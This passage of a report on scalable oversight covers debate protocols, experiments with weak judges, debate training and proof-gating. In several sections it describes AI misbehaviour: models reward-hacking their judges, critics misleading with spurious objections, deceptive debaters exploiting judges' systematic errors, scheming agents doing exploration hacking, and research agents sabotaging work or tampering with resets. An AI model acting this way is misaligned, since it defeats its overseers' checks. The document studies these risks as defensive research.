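The other approach is to stop requiring the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out, the critic only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The author is the prover and the critic is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

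1. The prover answers the question and splits its answer into a small number of subclaims, q.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, for d levels in total, until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover wins points if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's new probabilities imply a higher or lower probability for a claim than the estimator gave earlier. In the last round, the estimator's earlier probability is compared with the human judgement instead. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The number of points at stake rises each round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when the discrepancy is exposed than it gained before.

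The estimator sets odds like a bookmaker, and the prover gains only by finding odds that are wrong. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can't profit because it doesn't know where the flaw is, whereas in the original debate the author could win because the critic didn't know.

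This causes trouble for some honest provers. Suppose ten subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs all of them. A dishonest estimator can give each a probability of 90% and insist that exactly one is false. Each probability is off by only 0.1, but the estimator's account makes the conclusion false. The prover can point to only one small error at a time and may never recover what it lost on the main claim.

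Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ. If a claim is true whenever most published studies support it, and two thirds do, then a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which gives ρ = 4.

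An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who joined the project, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it. The version of July 2026 uses the probability that each subclaim is wrong taken by itself, and proves two things:

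- Completeness: if the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
- Soundness: for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation.

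A prover that is right 90% of the time can therefore earn only about 90% of what an honest one earns. Soundness holds even if the argument is unstable, so the risk for a bank that isn't sure about stability is that it loses good answers, not that it accepts bad ones.

However, the guarantee applies only to averages over many questions. A prover that lies about one question in a million loses almost none of its reward, and for the bank that could be the question that matters. The theorem also proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs that estimator with a procedure nobody could run, because every step requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

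The estimator also has to be at least as capable as the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build it out of many calls to the prover's own strategy, and their bound on the number of calls includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. They describe the two sides' effort as comparable because this factor doesn't grow with the length of the question. Prover-estimator debate removes the need for a critic far stronger than the author, but the bank could not rely on the theorem if it used last year's weaker model as the estimator.

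### How little can the judge read?

All of this concerns what the debaters have to compute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the judge's time, using debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly.

A computation can be laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. The author writes down the value of every gate, and the critic writes down the address of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that address, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates.

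The judge's reasoning about a debate is also a computation, so the debaters can argue about it in the same way. This leads to the main theorem, that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE with some extra advice that depends only on the length of the question. Debate can therefore decide everything in the 2018 result while the judge reads very little.

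Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs to read around 20 bits to decide a question of a million bits, however hard the question is. This looks slightly optimistic, since their formula gives about 63 bits if the judge's reasoning needs a circuit with n³ gates, where n is the length of the question in bits, but 63 bits is still very little to read. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge cannot read many fewer than log₂ n bits, even by choosing at random which ones to read.

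The judge needs to read so little because the critic finds the faulty gate. Like the 2018 work, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open what happens when that power is limited. It removes the judge's reading time as an obstacle, which helps when the judge is a person, but it does not address obfuscated arguments.

### Replacing the critic's insight with random checks

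*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that needs almost no insight from the critic. The author splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, the author loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random to examine further. After d levels, a person judges the claim that remains.

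In the earlier example of published studies, if the author says that two thirds of them support a claim when most don't, it must be lying about at least a sixth of all the studies. A critic that picks at random from the two thirds has at least a one in four chance of picking a lie. If the author says that 50 studies out of 99 support the claim, one lie is enough to create a false majority, and a random pick would find it only one time in 50. The critic can reject this second argument as too sensitive.

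For other kinds of argument, the critic gives each subclaim a weight. Every set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if reversed must weigh at least 1 in total, and the critic makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability parameter ρ. The critic then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the subclaims that the author lied about form one of those sets, so they weigh at least 1 out of at most ρ, and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of catching the author is at least 1/ρ^d.

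With ρ = 4 and d = 5, each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. About 3,000 runs, each ending in a single human judgement, would catch it with 95% probability. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, checking every final claim would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. They hold for each question rather than only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false, so a much more capable author gains no advantage. When that dependence is as simple as a majority vote, an ordinary trusted program could probably play the critic.

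Random checks do badly when every part of an argument has to be right. The bank's program of 2²⁰ steps gives the correct total only if both halves are correct, and each half is correct only if both of its own halves are, down to single steps, so ρ = 2 and d = 20. The chance of catching a lie is one in 2²⁰, the same as for a guessing critic in the original debate. The claim that the payment function approves no unauthorised request has the same structure, because approving a single one makes the claim false.

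Li and colleagues prove that if the critic and judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them, any protocol needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d, even if they can see the author's whole argument. This number includes questions that the critic answers by predicting what people would say. Further progress would need a way to learn about human judgements without asking for them, but the known methods from interactive proof theory require the checker's code.

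In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, which are often fragile, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. For the bank, that would mean proving that the code meets its specification and debating whether the specification captures what the bank wants.

### What each protocol needs

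| Protocol | Gap between judge and debaters | Gap between debaters | What the judge must get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original debate (2018) | Exponential | The honest side must be able to find the flaw, which may take far more power than the liar has | One step |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Large, if the author can write out an argument that people could check | Any, if the honest side can work through the whole argument | One step, or the typical verdict of many raters |
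| Prover-estimator debate | Large, if the argument is stable | The estimator must be somewhat stronger than a dishonest prover; an honest prover can face any estimator | One small claim |
| Debate with minimal reading | Exponential | As in the original debate | The critic's address and one logic gate |
| Debate with random checks | Large, if the argument is stable and shallow | Any, because the critic only needs to sample | One small claim per run, and whether the subclaims settle the main claim |

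All five results depend on the requirement in the last column, though it looks undemanding. If the clerk gave the wrong verdict on 1% of single steps, a lie would succeed at about 10,000 steps in a program of 2²⁰ steps. A dishonest author that can predict the clerk's mistakes needs only one of them, and the honest critic will lead the debate to it. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the clerk makes the same mistake each time. Random checks don't help either, because the author chooses how to split the claim and can rest it on subclaims that the clerk will wrongly accept.

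The protocol for varying judgements copes with raters who disagree, but it treats their typical verdict as the truth. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work if the judge is wrong on a limited set of questions. Barnes and Christiano had already found that their judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about the final claims for the honest side to win, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A more capable debater is also likely to predict a judge's mistakes better, so even a protocol that tolerates any gap in theory needs a judge whose mistakes are too rare, or too hard to predict, for debaters to exploit.

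## Do weaker judges follow the arguments of stronger debaters?

The theorems on debate assume that the judge gets the last step right. Researchers have tested how often real judges do, using both people and weaker AI models. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed, to see whether adding an opponent helps the judge.

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had strong models read a science-fiction story and argue about it before judges who couldn't see it. Debate beat consultancy, as it had in similar work by Michael and colleagues a year earlier. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none on tasks without a hidden text.

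A clerk judging the payment function has the harder task. The clerk can see every line of the code but doesn't understand it, and a debater can't fix that by quoting a missing passage.

### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that were weaker than the debaters. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They had known correct answers or test cases, so the researchers could check every verdict.

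They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Accuracy alone can make a poor judge look good. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge does its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
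| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

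The gap in solo ability doesn't explain these results. Qwen3.5-122B's solo accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and gpt-oss-120B's was 8.7 points higher than its judge's, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that do fit the pattern. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at making this distinction, within the margin of error. Those judges also did much less of their own checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

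Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so the explanation may instead be that a judge needs some minimum capability to use a critic.

Where debate helped, it mostly improved soundness, which is what the bank would want. The judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, with little loss of completeness, since their rate of rejecting right ones hardly changed.

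The judges in those three pairs ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. This is encouraging if the gap widens, because a better critic then makes the judge more accurate. But the judge also repeats the critic's mistakes, which were mostly approvals of wrong solutions. These critics weren't trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive critic could help get faulty code installed at the bank just by agreeing with the author. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding the critic for winning, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models with such rewards.

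Later rounds rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique, which takes less compute. The experiment is also weak evidence about the long debates in the theorems, where the judge's task becomes easy only after many rounds.

### People and models as judges

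*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy argued for a true statement and the other for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose between the statements before and after the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

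The debate raised the share of participants who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The project's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so the main result is based on roughly a fifth of them.

Guessing would have given 50%, so 57.6% is low accuracy for a safety check. If the clerk did equally well on payment functions, and was as reliable on faulty code as on good code, about four in ten faulty functions would still get through. The bank could act only on verdicts the judge feels sure of, but the gain would be limited. In pooled data from two of the experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those where the participant reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold.

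Reading the debates affected AI judges very differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than chance. The larger models had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training, which would explain why they had little to gain, but not why the small ones lost so much.

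Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate gap. They cite a 2024 finding by Kenton's team that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. The AI judges in the new study fit this pattern, since Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 and the small open models too far below it. The human participants don't fit it well, because they improved even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters.

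One explanation is that people and models differ in more than capability. Models have been trained extensively to answer questions but perhaps very little to judge debates. The researchers didn't vary the gap deliberately, so the idea that an intermediate gap is best is still a guess.

### Can style beat substance?

A judge can also go wrong by responding to how an argument sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to appeal to a known bias, such as the tendency to be impressed by length or technical language. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

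On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four biases had a significant effect when tested separately. The 8.6-point shift probably overstates the effect of an average attempt, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But it may understate what a capable model could achieve if it had practised against human judges or knew something about the person judging.

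People who noticed the manipulation resisted it somewhat, but only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a biased style. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with an AI judge, found the opposite bias. The second speaker had a significant advantage when it could see what the first had just said. Developers can mostly remove the effect of speaking order by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the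 judge their arguments in both orders. The effect of style is harder to deal with because every argument has to be written in some style.

The 2025 experiment also offers some support for the hope that honesty has an advantage. It used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and recorded which answer each model favoured before the debate. Models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for that answer. But nobody had trained them to argue against their own views, and a separate AI evaluator rated their arguments more highly when they argued against those views. Training them to do this could plausibly remove the advantage.

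### Training models by debate

Debate is meant for training models as well as checking their answers. Training is a harder test of the judge, because a model rewarded for winning the judge's approval will tend to discover what the judge gets wrong. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward and neglects the intended task.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without a critic. The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Neither model had access to the true answers. Without a critic, the model wrote a solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts, and the reward was the share that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued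 the solution was wrong. The two roles split the reward, so if six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solution-writing role received 0.75 and the critic role 0.25.

Without a critic, the model got better at convincing the judge, so its rewards rose even as its accuracy in maths fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. On problems the model hadn't trained on, peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model rewarded according to the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's feedback without a critic and training on the true answers.

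The gain of two percentage points is small, and the stability probably matters more, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

These benefits depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the author became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

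A word limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle fault. A critic of the payment function can easily name a request that the code wrongly approves in 150 words, but may need more to explain how five parts of the system interact. More capable authors can presumably hide subtler faults, which take longer to explain, while more capable critics would do more damage if the limit were lifted. The trade-off therefore seems likely to get worse as the capability gap widens.

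Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The model learned to exploit this judge faster. Letting the author reply to the critic offset much of the damage, bringing the final accuracy close to that of the normal judge with no reply. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found. More debate seems to help mainly when the judge is too weak to manage without it.

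That is encouraging, but the debates were less so. The critic mostly bluffed, and the author responded with more forceful persuasion. The judge improved anyway, perhaps because the author's reply drew its attention back to the mathematics.

In preliminary runs of a smaller experiment, using a fixed critic that didn't train alongside the author worked no better than using no critic. A bank that used last year's model as its critic might have the same problem. In another small experiment, the researchers trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, which suggests that the bottleneck was persuading the judge.

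### What a wider gap does to the judge

A simple model shows how these results have opposing effects on the chance of catching a fault. Let c be the chance that the critic finds a fault in bad code, and v the chance that the judge accepts a valid objection it hears. If the judge would never find the fault alone, the scheme catches it with probability c × v.

Suppose this year's critic finds 70% of faults and the judge accepts 90% of valid objections, so the bank catches 63% of faulty functions. If next year's critic finds 95%, but the faults are now so subtle that the judge accepts only 60% of valid objections, the bank catches 57%. These numbers are invented, but however good the critic becomes, the scheme can't catch a larger share of faults than v, the share of valid objections the judge accepts. The judge also has to reject invalid objections, or it will throw away good code.

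Whether v falls depends on the kind of dispute. An objection that the clerk can test by running the function stays just as easy to check however capable the critic is. But v is likely to fall when settling the dispute requires following a long chain of reasoning, because a more capable author is better at hiding faults and defending them.

The capability gaps in these experiments were all much smaller than the one people worry about. In Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems by itself and the trained author 74.7%, a difference of only 8 points. Gemini 3 Flash was much further behind its debater, but it could still check a proposed answer to a puzzle it had failed to solve. The participants in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues knew far less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5, but each debate was about a simple factual statement and needed no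 long reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert had verified them. Opus 4.5 was also well behind the frontier by the time the study came out.

Kenton and colleagues used a judge and debaters with similar designs and training, so they accept that a gap between people and a superhuman model might cause different kinds of failure. But they argue that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a small gap is the realistic one to test.

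The debaters were also easier to deal with than a scheming model would be. Kenton and colleagues instructed some of the models that wrote solutions to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because correct solutions earned more reward. They call this a mild test. A scheming model might want to protect its goals from training, whereas a model that merely follows an instruction has no reason to protect that instruction.

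### Systematic errors and juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of their argument, diverse juries may reduce this risk, and a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards matters more than its average performance.

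Suppose each member of an 11-person jury is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority will then be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if a common misconception makes each juror wrong 80% of the time on one claim in a hundred, the majority will be wrong on those claims 98.8% of the time. A test on a representative sample would still put the jury's overall error rate at about 2%, but a debater that could always steer the debate to those claims would almost never lose. Adding more jurors would make the majority even more likely to be wrong on them.

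Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined human judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best human result in the study. Discussion among the judges produced no gain beyond that from the debate.

Voting among copies of one AI model brought no significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three. Discussion could also spread mistakes. In panels of seven copies, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

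So diversity seems to help, although the researchers changed the models and the personas together and can't say which made the difference. They also had the debaters argue for assigned statements, so the results describe typical claims and not the worst ones a debater could find. As the gap widens, an argument may include a step that no one on the jury can follow, and the jurors could then all make the same mistake, even if their different backgrounds give them different biases.

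### What is needed besides a good judge

Even with a reliable judge, a developer would need further arguments to show that a model trained by debate is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what those arguments would be. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on questions that would take a person one to three weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The safety case makes four claims:

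1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below some limit ε while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

The first claim means that training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing its strategy. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. A scheming critic might never use a type of counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The company would need evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence.

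The 2026 training runs show how hard this is to establish. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the author and critic against each other, and both seemed to stop improving by roughly 40% of the way through training. This plateau doesn't rule out a better strategy, and the performance of the critic trained on true answers suggests that the model had abilities the game wasn't bringing out.

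Most of the research on judges bears on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that examines every possible argument and counterargument and gets a verdict on each branch. The debate has to reach the same answers as this process, which requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. For this they relied on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had not yet published. The imaginary process also has to reach the truth, which requires judges with small systematic errors. Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so a model would imitate human judges, and the company would have to show that the imitation is accurate and that the judge model isn't scheming.

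For the third claim, the company keeps training the agent while it is in use, running debates about its actions and rewarding it as before. If the agent's behaviour starts to drift, this training should correct it, provided the updates are frequent enough.

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, where it takes many bad actions to cause harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1%, which allows about 10 errors. If sabotaging the research takes 50 bad actions, the company is probably safe, even if every error is as harmful as it could be, but if one bad action is enough, harm is almost certain.

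The runs also have to be isolated from each other. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows about 1,000 errors, and if copies of the agent could coordinate, they might concentrate 50 of those errors in one run. Resetting the data centre makes this harder. But Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

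Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case along these lines with current techniques. Their sketch also assumes an agent that is only slightly better than people, partly because a far more capable one might manipulate its own training. Continued training can make the agent more capable while it is in use, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to do the same harm. The company would then have to reconsider the fourth claim even if the error rate had stayed the same.

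## Why can a simple checker verify a proof from a far more capable model?

A debate judge makes mistakes, and a capable debater can learn to predict them. Proof-gating replaces the judge with a proof checker, which applies the same fixed rules whoever wrote the proof. In return, the bank has to state its claim in a formal language. For the payment function, let F(x, r) be the function's answer to a request x when the bank's records are r, and let A(x, r) mean that the request is authorised. The claim is:

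∀x ∀r: F(x, r) = approve → A(x, r)

This extends the earlier specification, that the function approves no unauthorised request, to cover every state of the records. People still have to judge whether A captures what the bank means by "authorised".

A single bad request is enough to refute the claim, but no single request can prove it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes the same problem with automated solvers. If a solver finds an attack, it can output the attack for people to check. If it finds none, people have to trust that result unless the solver also outputs a proof.

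### A proof in seven lines

A formal proof is a list of statements in which each line is either an allowed starting point or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Suppose a request is authorised if its credentials are valid and the account holds enough money, and the model's function checks both. The proof assumes that some request is approved but unauthorised, and derives a contradiction:

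| Line | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | If the function approves the request, the credentials are valid | The code |
| 2 | If the function approves the request, the account holds enough money | The code |
| 3 | The function approves the request | Assumption |
| 4 | The credentials are invalid or the account holds too little money | Assumption |
| 5 | The credentials are valid | Lines 1 and 3 |
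| 6 | The account holds enough money | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 4, 5 and 6 |

The checker compares lines 1 and 2 with the code and confirms that lines 3 and 4 together are the opposite of the claim. At line 5, it looks up lines 1 and 3 and confirms that they have the form "if P then Q" and "P", where Q is line 5. It checks line 6 the same way. At line 7, it confirms that lines 5 and 6 rule out both halves of line 4. None of this requires knowing what a credential is. If the model had cited the wrong lines, the checker would have rejected the proof, even though the claim is true.

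The checker never has to search for the lines it needs, because the proof lists them. Philipp's system uses a proof format with the same feature, which keeps the checker simple enough to prove correct. One of his checkers handled proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

The seven lines don't specify a payer, recipient or amount, so one short proof can cover all 10²¹ combinations. A real function of a few hundred lines would need a much longer proof, with a separate argument for each route through the code that ends in "approve". But there might be only dozens of those routes, which is manageable.

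### What soundness promises

Three conditions guarantee that the checker accepts only true statements:

- Every allowed starting point is true.
- Every rule leads from true statements only to true statements.
- The checker accepts a line only if it is an allowed starting point or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules.

Suppose an accepted proof contained a false line, and consider the first one. It can't be a starting point, because those are true. It must therefore follow by a rule from earlier lines, which are all true, but the rules never lead from true lines to a false one. So there is no first false line, and the conclusion is true. (For lines that rest on an assumption, "true" here means "true if the assumption holds".) For every statement S and every text p that a model might submit as a proof:

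Check(S, p) = accept → S is true

This argument doesn't depend on the model's capability. A more capable model can choose p more cleverly, but the promise covers every possible p, including texts that no person would think of. As long as the three conditions hold, the probability that the checker accepts a false claim is zero, however wide the capability gap.

A proof checker does not guarantee completeness. Some true statements have no proof, or none short enough to write down, and a weak model may fail to find a proof that exists.

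### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length, but finding one can take vastly longer. If a prover could choose among 20 moves at each step, there would be about 10⁶⁵ candidate proofs of 50 steps. A capable prover is good at guessing which moves to try, and the checker doesn't need that skill.

The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the work took about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. One independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. Finding the proof therefore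 took about 2,000 times as long as the slower check.

No person could have checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by reading it. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he is presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. A day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Proof-gating is meant for cases like this, where the model has gone beyond what its overseers can follow.

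The reviewers still had to confirm what the proof established. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they checked that its statement matched Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that failed either check might have established an easier statement or assumed the answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

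Most AI proof attempts on open problems fail. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a Google DeepMind system, which Aarhus University identifies as AlphaProof Nexus. The system resolved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

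*OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the system keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps in the proof. Language models revise the sketches using feedback from Lean, and can call a specialised prover, AlphaProof, to fill individual gaps. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that a basic agent that alternated between writing and checking could solve the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

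Failing on 97% of the Erdős problems wasted money, but nobody had to sort good proofs from bad ones by hand, as someone would have with answers written in ordinary prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". A proof checker would have rejected the solutions with faulty reasoning, but it would have accepted a valid proof of a misread problem.

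AI can now prove far more than it could in 2024. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) traces the progress from AlphaProof's silver-medal performance at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad to two systems that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a university competition. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Clay Institute prize problem, and wrote it out fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The checker needs no more mathematical insight to check these results than to check an olympiad proof. Better provers therefore allow proof-gating to approve more correct results without making it more likely to approve false ones.

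Progress on verifying software, which matters more to the bank, is less certain. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports that a freely available model found five previously unknown bugs in 57 open-source projects. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes companies that hope to verify in hours or days programs that take experts years. But he reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems, because software is messier than mathematics.

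### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, explored an extreme form of proof-gating in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to make a possibly hostile AI safe by only letting it answer questions, but Bob keeps finding ways it could still influence people. Alice imagines sealing it in a chamber on the Moon and limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a few bits of advice could steer people towards building another hostile AI.

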